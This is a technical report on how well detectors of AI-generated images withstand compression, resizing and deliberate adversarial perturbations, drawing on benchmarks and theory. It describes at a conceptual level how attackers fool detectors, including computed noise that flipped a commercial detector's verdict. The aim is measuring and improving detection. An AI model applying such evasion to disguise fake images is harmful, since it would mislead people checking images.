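# Adversarial and transformation robustness of synthetic image detectors, and how to measure them together

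## What is a synthetic image detector, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A synthetic image detector is a program that estimates how likely it is that a picture came from a generative model rather than a camera. Models such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney generate photograph-like images from text, and people have used them to fake news events and impersonate others. Companies now sell detection as a service, and many published detectors score almost perfectly on unaltered test images. But platforms usually compress and shrink the images they host, and people sometimes alter images specifically to fool a detector. A detector is robust if it keeps working under such changes, though robustness to routine processing and robustness to deliberate attacks are different properties and need different measurements.

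*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of deliberately altered images, represents a detector as a function $f$. The function takes the pixel values of an image $x$, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The detector classifies the image as generated if $f(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and as real otherwise.

A detector can miss a generated image or flag a real one. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real images that it wrongly flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of generated images that it catches. Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers both. *AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can cause each error deliberately. In a removal attack, someone changes a generated image until the detector passes it as real. In a forgery attack, someone changes a real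 image until the detector flags it, for example to discredit an authentic photograph.

### What detectors measure

Most detectors are passive, meaning they rely on traces the generator leaves unintentionally. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for the field in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained a standard convolutional network, which processes an image through layers of small sliding filters, on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. The trained network also worked well on images from most of ten other generators. These generators all build images by repeatedly enlarging a coarse grid of features, which tends to leave regular patterns among neighbouring pixels.

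The method broke down when generators changed. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, found that this network still recognised over 99% of real images but caught only 3 to 5% of the output of three newer generators. It had learned ProGAN's kind of pattern, and anything without that pattern counted as real. Their remedy was to stop training the features. They took CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and used it unchanged to convert each picture into 768 numbers. On top they trained only a linear classifier, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. Accuracy on unseen types of generator rose by 23 percentage points. (Failure on a new generator is a failure of generalisation. Robustness concerns what happens when the generator stays the same and the picture changes.)

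*Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that scores each 9-by-9-pixel patch of an image separately and averages the scores. Patches this small contain texture but almost no subject matter, so the detector relies mostly on local traces.

Reconstruction-based detectors need no training on real and generated examples. Stable Diffusion and similar models generate an image in compressed form, which the decoder half of an autoencoder then expands into pixels. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) uses the whole autoencoder to compress an image and expand it again, then measures how much the result differs from the original. Generated images are nearly unchanged, while real photographs lose detail, so a small difference suggests that the image was generated. The method depends on having the right autoencoder. For images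 from Stable Diffusion 1.5, average precision (a ranking score for which guessing would give about 0.5 here) was 0.988 with the model's own autoencoder and 0.606 with that of another generator, Kandinsky 2.1.

The strongest recent detectors are much larger. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which leading teams started from general-purpose vision networks, as Ojha and colleagues did, but retrained them in full on heavily degraded images. One entry combined two networks with seven billion parameters each.

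A watermark detector instead checks for a signal that someone deliberately embedded when the image was made. Google's system, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) document in *SynthID-Image*, has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The operator can set the detection threshold from probability alone. Guo and colleagues choose theirs so that an unmarked image matches by chance less than once in 10,000 times, which for a 32-bit mark means that at least 27 bits must agree. A watermark detector can't identify images from generators that add no mark. In this report, "detector" means a passive detector unless stated otherwise.

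### An uploaded picture and an altered one

In 2023 a generated news picture spread across social media and affected the stock market, although others quickly exposed it as fake. Suppose someone had uploaded a copy 1,024 pixels square. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) measured how three platforms change such a file. Facebook would shrink it to 720 pixels wide and save it again as a JPEG at a quality between 61 and 92, depending on the image. Telegram would shrink it to 800 pixels high and use quality 85. X would keep its size and recompress it at quality 87. To imitate what happens when other users then pass the image on, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a test set whose images went through two to six rounds of sending on eight messaging and social platforms.

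All this processing weakens the traces that a detector needs, but none of it depends on the detector. Facebook would apply the same rules to a holiday snapshot. It is therefore natural to measure robustness statistically, by how often the detector's verdict is still correct after the changes that pictures ordinarily undergo.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, supply a precise form for this. Let $E$ be the error set, the collection of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For a detector, $E$ contains the generated images that score below $\tau$ and the real images that score $\tau$ or more. Let $q$ be the distribution of processed images: draw a picture at random, draw a transformation at random, and apply it. Then

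$$\text{transformation robustness} = P_{x \sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,].$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote the same quantity as an average over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. A detector that withstands JPEG compression but fails on blur therefore scores well if $q$ consists mostly of JPEG compression. Nobody knows the true mix, so test designers have to choose one. In the robustness track of the 2026 competition, the organisers applied one to five randomly chosen distortions in a row to each image. They used 36 types of distortion over the whole event.

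Eddoubi and colleagues did something else with the 2023 picture. They submitted it to Sightengine, a commercial detector, which rated it fake with 70% confidence. They then added noise that they had computed to mislead a detector, and Sightengine rated the result real with 91% confidence. An average over typical changes has no bearing on this case, because the noise was anything but typical. What matters is whether any wrong verdict lies within reach of the original picture. Let $p$ be the distribution of unprocessed images, and let $d(x, E)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the detector gets wrong. Then

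$$\text{adversarial robustness} = P_{x \sim p}\,[\,d(x, E) > \epsilon\,],$$

the share of images with no error within distance $\epsilon$.

Both formulas use the same set $E$. The first measures how much of the processed-image distribution falls inside $E$, and the second measures how close $E$ comes to ordinary images. A thin region of $E$ right next to an image therefore has little effect on the first value but determines the second.

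Ford and colleagues assume, for both kinds of robustness, that changing an image leaves its correct label the same. This assumption is harmless for mild changes, since a generated picture is still generated after compression. Their definition also lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for every image. The worst-case formula that Hendrycks and Dietterich quote, read literally, uses the single perturbation that does the most damage across the whole dataset, which is a weaker threat.

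### How large a change, and how much the attacker knows

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. Most work on detectors uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files usually store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8. The Euclidean norm, $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

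These norms permit different changes. A 256-by-256 RGB image has 196,608 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 13.9. With that length as the Euclidean limit, an attacker could make this faint change to the whole image or turn just an 8-by-8 square from black to white. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 would permit the faint change but rule out the square.

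Uploading an image to Facebook shifts its pixel values by about four steps in 255 (root mean square), and uploading it to X shifts them by about three, based on the average squared errors that Dell'Anna and colleagues report. The shifts from this ordinary processing are of the same order of size as an adversarial perturbation at 8/255, and differ from it far more in direction than in magnitude.

A small budget does not guarantee an invisible change. Eddoubi and colleagues measured how similar their altered images were to the originals using SSIM, which equals 1 for identical pictures. SSIM averaged 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible. After uploads to the three platforms, SSIM was between 0.92 and 0.95.

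What an attacker can find within the budget depends on access to the detector:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can calculate which change to each pixel shifts the score fastest. The usual procedure, projected gradient descent, repeats that calculation in small steps.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on other detectors, the surrogates, and then tries it on the target. The noise that fooled Sightengine came from a published academic detector.
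- In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target and adjusts the perturbation according to the answers. Some services return a score and others only a verdict, which gives the attacker less to go on.

Many papers call both transfer attacks and query attacks "black-box". The difference matters to whoever runs a detector, because they can limit the number of queries, but an attacker can prepare a transfer attack without making any.

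Reconstruction-based detectors don't fit this scheme well. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) point out in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that such a detector has no trained classifier whose parameters could stay secret. It uses an autoencoder instead, and anyone who made the image with an openly available model already has that model's autoencoder. The detector works best when it uses the same autoencoder, but the attacker then has white-box access to it.

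Access also affects how to interpret results. Adversarial robustness is defined by the distance to the nearest error, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network at realistic scale. Experimenters instead search for errors and report what they find. A successful attack proves that an error lies within the budget, but a failed one may only mean that the search was weak, so measured adversarial robustness tends to be too high.

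### Turning scores into a result

Both definitions require a threshold, but many papers avoid choosing one and report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC is almost necessary for reconstruction-based detectors, because they come with no threshold and their scores shift between datasets.

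Take two invented detectors, each tested on five real and five generated images:

| | Scores of real images | Scores of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 |
| Detector B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

There are 25 ways to pair a generated image with a real one. For each detector, the generated image scores higher in 21 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.84. If no real image may be flagged, detector A needs a threshold above 0.90 and catches one of the five generated images, while detector B needs a threshold above 0.50 and catches four. This measure is the TPR at a fixed FPR. At an FPR of zero, the TPR is 20% for A and 80% for B. Actual tests fix the FPR at a level such as 1% or 0.1%, and need thousands of real images to estimate it.

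Gowal and colleagues consider AUROC too insensitive for deployment, because most of the curve covers false positive rates that no service could tolerate. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that X publishes about 3,000 images a second. If nearly all of them were real, even a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 30 images every second.

AUROC can also stay the same when a transformation makes a detector fail. Suppose detector B uses a threshold of 0.55 and compression halves all its scores. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.84, but the highest-scoring generated image now scores 0.45 and the detector misses every generated image. Choosing a new threshold for the compressed images would hide this failure, so Gowal and colleagues keep one threshold for all transformations, as a deployed system must.

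Under attack, the AUROC can fall below 0.5, which means that generated images tend to score lower than real ones. How fast it falls depends partly on which images the experimenters alter. Demchenko and colleagues perturb only generated images, as someone hiding a fake would. Eddoubi and colleagues perturb real images too, which raises their scores while those of generated images fall, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable. Eddoubi and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effect of a perturbation's size from the effect of designing it to fool a detector. Random noise held to the same $\ell_\infty$ limits lowered the AUROC by 10 to 16% of its original value, averaged over seven detectors. Adversarial noise computed on the other six detectors and tested on the seventh lowered it by 65 to 87%.

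## How much do compression, resizing and other ordinary processing weaken detectors?

Ordinary processing can weaken a detector slightly or almost completely, depending on the detector and its training. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven published detectors on images saved as JPEGs at quality 50. The share of generated images the detectors caught fell from 47% to 6% on average. The winning detectors in the 2026 competition still ranked a generated image above a real one 97% of the time after up to five distortions in a row.

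### How processing removes a trace

Many of the traces that generators leave are faint, fine patterns among neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression discards this kind of detail first, because people barely notice its absence. The encoder works in four steps:

1. It converts the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour at a lower resolution.
2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
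3. It rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine, and records the strength of each.
4. It divides each strength by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Finer patterns generally have larger steps, and a lower quality setting enlarges all of them.

The rounding, called quantisation, causes most of the damage. Suppose a flat grey area carries a checkerboard trace, with pixels alternately 7 levels lighter and darker than the grey. Its strongest component has a strength of about 46. At quality 50, the standard step for that component is 99, so it rounds to zero and the whole checkerboard disappears. At quality 90, the step is only 20, and even a checkerboard of 2 levels would survive. *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with Lora-based Pairwise Training* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes JPEG as a low-pass filter, which keeps broad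 patterns and erases fine ones.

Resampling removes detail in a different way. When Facebook shrinks an image from 1,024 to 720 pixels wide, the smaller grid can't represent any pattern that repeats in less than about 2.8 of the original pixels. A generator that doubles the size of a feature grid tends to leave a pattern that repeats every two pixels, which shrinking either removes or turns into a coarser pattern.

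Resizing can also add misleading traces to an image, because it calculates each new pixel from its neighbours, much as a generator does. Many detectors resize every image before examining it. When Li and colleagues cropped images instead of resizing them for one detector, SAFE, its accuracy on real photographs rose from 63% to 97%, while its accuracy on generated images fell slightly.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves about 1% of the strength of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but almost three-quarters of one that repeats every eight pixels. Noise hides the trace without removing it. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 levels obscures a trace of one or two levels at any single pixel. Averaging over thousands of pixels could still recover a regular pattern, but a detector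 trained without noisy images would not have needed to learn to do this.

Some traces, such as colour statistics, are less fragile. In *Chroma Clues*, Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess (2026) found that a similarity measure used to train Stable Diffusion and other generators responds much more to errors in brightness than in colour. Training therefore does less to correct generators' colour statistics. A simple classifier based on those statistics reached 93% average accuracy across generators and held up well under six kinds of processing.

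Other detectors rely on features that generated images lack. In *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026) hypothesize that real photographs contain more varied fine detail than generated images. By removing that detail, compression could cause such a detector to misclassify real photographs as generated.

### When the file format gives the answer away

Researchers often collect real images from the web, where most are JPEGs, and save generated ones as PNGs, which preserve every pixel. JPEG compression leaves marks, including faint edges between blocks and frequency coefficients that cluster at multiples of the quantization step sizes. A classifier trained on such data can separate real from generated images by these marks alone. It will then score almost perfectly on test images collected in the same way, but call a generated image real once it is saved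 as a JPEG.

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) takes a precaution against this. It trains on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage, a public dataset whose real images are JPEGs, and first saves the generated images as JPEGs at quality 96. It also trains a network in the usual way, with only the labels "real" and "generated", and finds that this makes the network's internal features separate images by JPEG quality as well.

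Two results for the detector SAFE suggest that the file format of training images can matter a lot. When Li and colleagues trained it on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, it distinguished images made by a newer model, Stable Diffusion XL, from matching real ones with 98% accuracy. When trained on the re-saved Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, it scored 61% on the same part of the benchmark. The second training set also lacked ProGAN images, so the file format may not explain the whole gap.

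The organisers of the 2026 competition guarded against such shortcuts when they built their dataset. Gushchin and colleagues describe how the organisers matched the resolutions, aspect ratios and JPEG qualities of the generated images to those of the real ones. They also wrote the generators' prompts from descriptions of the real images, so that detectors could not tell the two apart by subject matter.

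### Why processed fakes pass as real

Li and colleagues' benchmark, AIGIBench, has 25 test sets. They include output from older and newer generators, face swaps, and pictures from social networks and AI art sites. The team retrained all eleven detectors on the same images and applied three kinds of processing separately. Averaged over the detectors, the results were:

| Processing | Real images classified correctly | Generated images caught |
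|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 47% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 98% | 6% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 4 | 92% | 19% |
| Halved in size, then enlarged again | 89% | 37% |

The higher accuracy on real images doesn't show that the detectors are robust, because a program that labeled every image real would score 100% on them. Most of these detectors label an image real when they find no evidence of generation, so processing that erases this evidence shifts their verdicts toward "real". Relying on file format to tell real images from generated ones would produce the same pattern, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two causes.

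Compression therefore makes a "real" verdict much less informative, but weakens a "generated" verdict only slightly. Suppose half of the images that someone checks are generated, and the detector performs like the average in the table. An image that passes as real has a 37% chance of being generated before compression and a 49% chance afterwards, which is almost the same as the 50% chance without a detector. A flag is correct 80% of the time before compression and 75% afterwards.

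Lowering the threshold would help some of these detectors but not others. SAFE caught no generated images after JPEG compression, and its average precision fell from 0.83 to 0.49, no better than guessing. The CLIP-based detector of Ojha and colleagues caught 33% of generated images after compression, down from 72%, but its average precision fell only from 0.76 to 0.72. Much of its failure was therefore a shift in scores, which a lower threshold could partly correct. Only Wang and colleagues' network, whose original training recipe includes JPEG compression, caught more generated images after compression, and the increase was small, from 12% to 17%.

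### How the damage grows with severity

*Learning Continuous Source Responses* varied the strength of each kind of processing, because a single quality setting can't show whether a detector fails gradually or all at once. The tests used the 20 AIGIBench test sets that contain fully generated images, and every detector kept its original decision rule throughout. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on real and generated images. Guessing would score 50%.

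| JPEG quality | UnivFD | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (same as unprocessed) | 74.7% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| 90 | 72.2% | 82.0% | 89.1% | 93.1% |
| 70 | 73.2% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 70.6% | 74.2% | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 64.8% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 90.4% |

UnivFD is Ojha and colleagues' detector. DDA trains on real and generated images whose pixels and frequencies have been aligned to reduce irrelevant differences between them. The paper proposes CuRe, which blends a real and a generated image in random proportions during training and has a large pretrained network estimate the proportion. The final classifier uses only 128 of the network's 1,024 feature directions, those that respond most to the change from real to generated and least to subject matter.

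GAPL and CuRe have almost the same accuracy on unprocessed images but differ by almost 16 points at quality 30, so clean accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy after compression. The comparison may favour CuRe, since CuRe's developers ran it and used other teams' released models for DDA and GAPL.

Resizing produced no such steady decline. GAPL did slightly better on images at half size (92.7%) and worse on images enlarged by 50% (85.7%). DDA did worse on the smaller images (75.4%) and better on the enlarged ones (86.9%). A single score for resizing would therefore depend on which sizes the tester chose. Under the strongest blur, UnivFD's score barely fell, while DDA's dropped to 70.0%.

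CuRe scored at least 90% in every test that applied a single operation. On RealChain, a separate benchmark that includes images with several degradations in sequence, it scored 79.7%, the best of the ten detectors compared. RealChain also uses different generators, which may explain part of the drop.

### What the best competition entries achieved

The 2026 competition tested sequences of distortions on a larger scale. Its dataset contains 108,750 real and 185,750 generated images from 42 generators, and the organisers distorted half of the validation and test images. Most of the 36 transformations are ordinary, such as blur and noise, but they also include neural compression and an attack that erases watermarks. Of 511 registered participants, 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. The organisers ranked them by AUROC on the distorted images alone. These are averages over the two final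 test sets:

| Team | Final rank | AUROC, undistorted | AUROC, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 1 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International | 2 | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 3 | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| INTSIG | 4 | 0.985 | 0.913 |
| Shallow Real | 9 | 0.995 | 0.834 |

Even the winner ranked more real-generated pairs in the wrong order when the images were distorted, 2.8% compared with 0.3%. Shallow Real did nearly as well as the winner on undistorted images but misranked 17% of the distorted pairs.

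All four leading teams adapted pretrained networks to heavily distorted images and added training images from outside the official set. Three also combined several networks. MICV used six and trained on millions of images, some from commercial generators. Ant International prepared its images at four levels of damage, the heaviest with six distortions per image.

These choices don't guarantee a good result. The team Shallow Real also started from a recent pretrained network, used the official distortions and added an outside dataset, but it used one smaller network. Another team, vincentlc, distorted every training image and finished fifth, scoring 0.873 on distorted images. The competition didn't vary these choices one at a time, so we can't tell from its results which of them made the difference.

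The robustness also required a lot of computing power. Ant International's system processes 2.2 images a second on a high-end graphics processor and uses almost all of the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. It would need about 1,400 such processors to keep up with the 3,000 images a second that X reportedly publishes.

Teams could also adapt to the test to some extent. TeleAI-TeleGuard added three types of distortion to its training after inspecting the validation images. The organisers limited this advantage by changing the distortions between stages and making them harder. Xia and colleagues, who describe that team's entry, report that the final private test had 2,500 images from 35 generators and used nine types of distortion, up from five in validation.

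### What happens on real platforms

Simulated processing may differ from what platforms do, so Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded 60,000 images to each of Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. They had trained six detectors only on images that no platform had processed. The table shows the effect of Facebook, the most damaging of the three, on generated faces from StyleGAN2 and on real faces. The training data for all six detectors included other images from both sources.

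| Detector | JPEG compression in training | Generated faces caught, before → after | Real faces classified correctly, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | No | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| P2G | No | 93% → 2% | 99% → 100% |
| CLIP-D | Yes | 94% → 80% | 95% → 79% |
| R50-ND | Yes | 100% → 85% | 100% → 96% |
| R50-E2P | Yes | 99% → 66% | 96% → 74% |
| MISLNet | Yes | 100% → 72% | 99% → 41% |

Like the AIGIBench detectors, the two detectors trained without JPEG compression classified nearly every image as real. The other four caught most of the generated faces but began to flag real ones. After Facebook's processing, MISLNet wrongly flagged 59% of real faces. A flag on a compressed image is therefore not always reliable, and results reported only for generated images would not show these false positives.

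Robustness also depends on the type of detector. NPR uses differences between pixels within 2 by 2 squares, which recompression usually destroys. P2G and CLIP-D both use CLIP, but only CLIP-D still recognised the StyleGAN2 faces, so pretrained features alone did not protect a detector. For Stable Diffusion XL images, however, both CLIP-based detectors still caught at least 97% after Facebook processed them, while NPR's detection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

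X serves as a useful control because it leaves images of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. NPR caught 43% of the 512-pixel images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after they passed through X. For the 1,024-pixel images from Stable Diffusion XL, which X does process, NPR's detection rate fell from 100% to 62%. This is good evidence that the processing caused the losses.

A viral picture goes through many such steps. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) imitated them in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* by making 124 copies of each of 100 real and 1,000 generated images. They made each copy from the original or an earlier copy by random cropping, resizing and compression, for up to five generations. The scores of real and generated images overlapped more with each generation. Averaged over six detectors, balanced accuracy was 79% on first-generation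 copies and 71% on a copy picked at random. The best of the six, B-Free, fell from 97% to 88%. It is trained on real images paired with generated reconstructions of them, which removes many irrelevant differences, including format.

The team also searched the web for copies of 162 viral pictures, 87 real and 75 fake, and found 9,646. On randomly chosen copies, the six detectors averaged 63%, and B-Free reached 78%. The copies' histories are unknown and may include more than five steps.

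Someone who checks a viral picture must therefore decide which copy to test. In the simulated trees, picking the largest copy gave worse results than picking at random (67% against 71%), because a large file may be a damaged image that someone later enlarged. Picking the copy that an automatic quality estimator rated highest gave 77%. Guillaro and colleagues ran the detector on every copy and gave less weight to scores from low-quality ones, which raised the average to 82% on the simulated trees and to 70% on the viral pictures.

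## Why might sensitivity to harmless changes signal vulnerability to deliberate ones?

If a detector classifies an image correctly but misclassifies a compressed copy, that copy is an error close to the original. By definition, an attacker who can choose any change of that size can do at least as much damage. Researchers have also made two stronger arguments. One is that errors under random noise imply other errors much closer to the image. The other is that harmless and deliberate changes both cause failures because classifiers rely on faint patterns that are easy to disturb. But withstanding ordinary processing does not show that a detector is safe from attack, because it can still have an error next to almost every image.

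### A flipped verdict limits the distance to the nearest error

Let $x$ be an image that the detector classifies correctly, and let $T(x)$ be the same image after a transformation. If the detector gets $T(x)$ wrong, then $T(x)$ belongs to the error set $E$, and the nearest error can't be further away than $T(x)$:

$$d(x, E) \le \lVert T(x) - x \rVert.$$

For JPEG compression, this distance is often within the range that attack researchers study. Engineers usually express compression damage as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which equals $-20\log_{10}$ of the root-mean-square change when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A PSNR of 32 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.025, or 6.4 levels out of 255. A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values, so the Euclidean length of the change is 0.025 times the square root of 196,608, or about 11.1. A perturbation that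 changes every pixel value by the full budget of 8/255 has a length of 13.9.

The comparison holds only for Euclidean distance. Compression at 32 decibels changes some pixel values by much more than 8 levels, particularly near sharp edges. The compressed image therefore usually lies outside a per-pixel budget of 8/255, and a wrong verdict on it doesn't prove that an error exists inside that budget.

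The bound also gives an upper limit on adversarial robustness without requiring an attack. If a transformation moves every image by at most $\epsilon$, the detector's adversarial robustness at $\epsilon$ can be no higher than its accuracy on the transformed images. The eleven AIGIBench detectors caught an average of 6% of generated images after JPEG compression at quality 50, so their adversarial robustness on generated images averaged at most 6% under a Euclidean budget large enough to cover that compression.

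The argument applies less directly to resizing and cropping. They change the number of pixels, so the distance between the original and altered images is undefined until someone restores the original size. Even a one-pixel sideways shift, which no viewer would notice, can produce a large Euclidean distance in a picture with fine texture.

### Errors in random noise imply closer errors

A compressed image reveals one error at one distance. Random noise gives more information, because a tester can add it many times and measure how often the detector fails. Ford and colleagues worked out what this error rate implies when the boundary between the two verdicts is flat, as it is for any linear classifier:

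1. The error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat surface. Let $D$ be the distance from the original image $x_0$ to that surface.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the surface affects the verdict. This part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has.
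3. The noisy image is an error if that number exceeds $D$. The error rate is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
4. Solving for the distance gives

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Suppose a detector gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, while the length of the noise is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values. For $n$ = 196,608 that length is about 44, so the nearest error is 190 times closer than a typical noisy copy. For a 32-by-32 image, which has 3,072 values, the ratio would be only 24.

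The two changes would also look very different. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a standard deviation of 25 levels and is plainly visible. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by 0.13 of a level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, but if every pixel had equal weight in the decision, moving about 13% of the values by one level each would have the same effect.

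Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how far the formula applies to them. They used object classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most images lay close to the predicted line.

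One ImageNet example shows how precise the formula is. A network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. This prediction covers only the kind of error that the noise revealed. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

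Some theory also covers curved boundaries. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had shown that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to boundaries that curve only slightly. Their theorem requires that, at every point of the boundary, a ball fits on each side with a radius at least $5n$ times the distance to the nearest error. With $n$ = 196,608 and a distance of 0.23, the radius would have to exceed 200,000, but no two images of this size are more than 443 apart. For realistic images, the theorem therefore covers only boundaries that are practically flat. The evidence for real networks comes from measurements, and Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates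 fitted several deep networks well.

The same theory applies to attackers who can only make changes within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has $m$ dimensions, the nearest error within it is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far away as the nearest error overall. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions would have to go ten times as far. In the example above, that is a distance of 2.3, still well below 13.9.

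### What holds for every detector

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It states that, among all error sets that contain a given share of the noisy copies, a half-space has the fewest noisy copies near it. If $\mu$ is the error rate under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for any $\epsilon \ge 0$

$$P\,[\,d(x, E) \le \epsilon\,] \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

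where $x$ is a random noisy copy of $x_0$. Setting $\epsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ turns the right-hand side into $\Phi(0)$, which is one half. So if the error rate is below 50%, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. With 1% errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23, whatever the detector's design.

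This is the same expression as before, but it now limits the distance from the median noisy image to the nearest error, not the distance from the original. Suppose a detector is right about every image within 44.5 of the original and wrong about every image further away. In 196,608 dimensions, the length of the noise hardly varies, averaging 44.3 with a standard deviation of 0.07. About 1% of the noisy copies therefore fall outside the safe region. Half of all the noisy copies are within 0.16 of an error, as the theorem requires, even though the original is 44.5 from the nearest one.

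No realistic detector looks like this, but Ford and colleagues found a milder case. A network trained on attacks against images of handwritten digits resisted small perturbations, but it classified only 78% of heavily noisy digits correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes and makes the decision boundary far from flat. A high error rate under noise therefore implies an error near the original image only if the boundary is reasonably flat between the original and noisy images.

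### Why a coordinated change has more effect than noise

Random noise is an inefficient way to change a detector's score because its effects at different pixels mostly cancel out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the difference between random and deliberate changes with a linear score, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ contains one weight for each pixel value in the image $x$.

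Suppose first that every value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. The average shift in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. Now suppose that every value moves by the same amount but in the direction given by the sign of its weight. All the contributions add up, and the score shifts by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights times $\epsilon$. The ratio of the two is

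$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{\lVert w\rVert_2} = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} \le \sqrt{n}.$$

The ratio reaches $\sqrt{n}$ when all weights have the same size, which is 443 for our 256-by-256 image. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio is about 354. If the score depends on only one pixel, the ratio is 1 and coordinating the changes has no advantage.

Suppose a generator leaves a checkerboard pattern in every image, making values alternately 2 levels too high and 2 levels too low. A detector measures the pattern's average strength over all 196,608 values and calls the image generated if the strength is at least 1 level. Randomly moving every value up or down by 8 levels typically changes the measured strength by 8/√196,608, or about 0.02 levels. But moving every value against the pattern by slightly more than 1 level makes the detector miss the image.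 This change has a Euclidean length of about 1.7 when values are scaled from 0 to 1.

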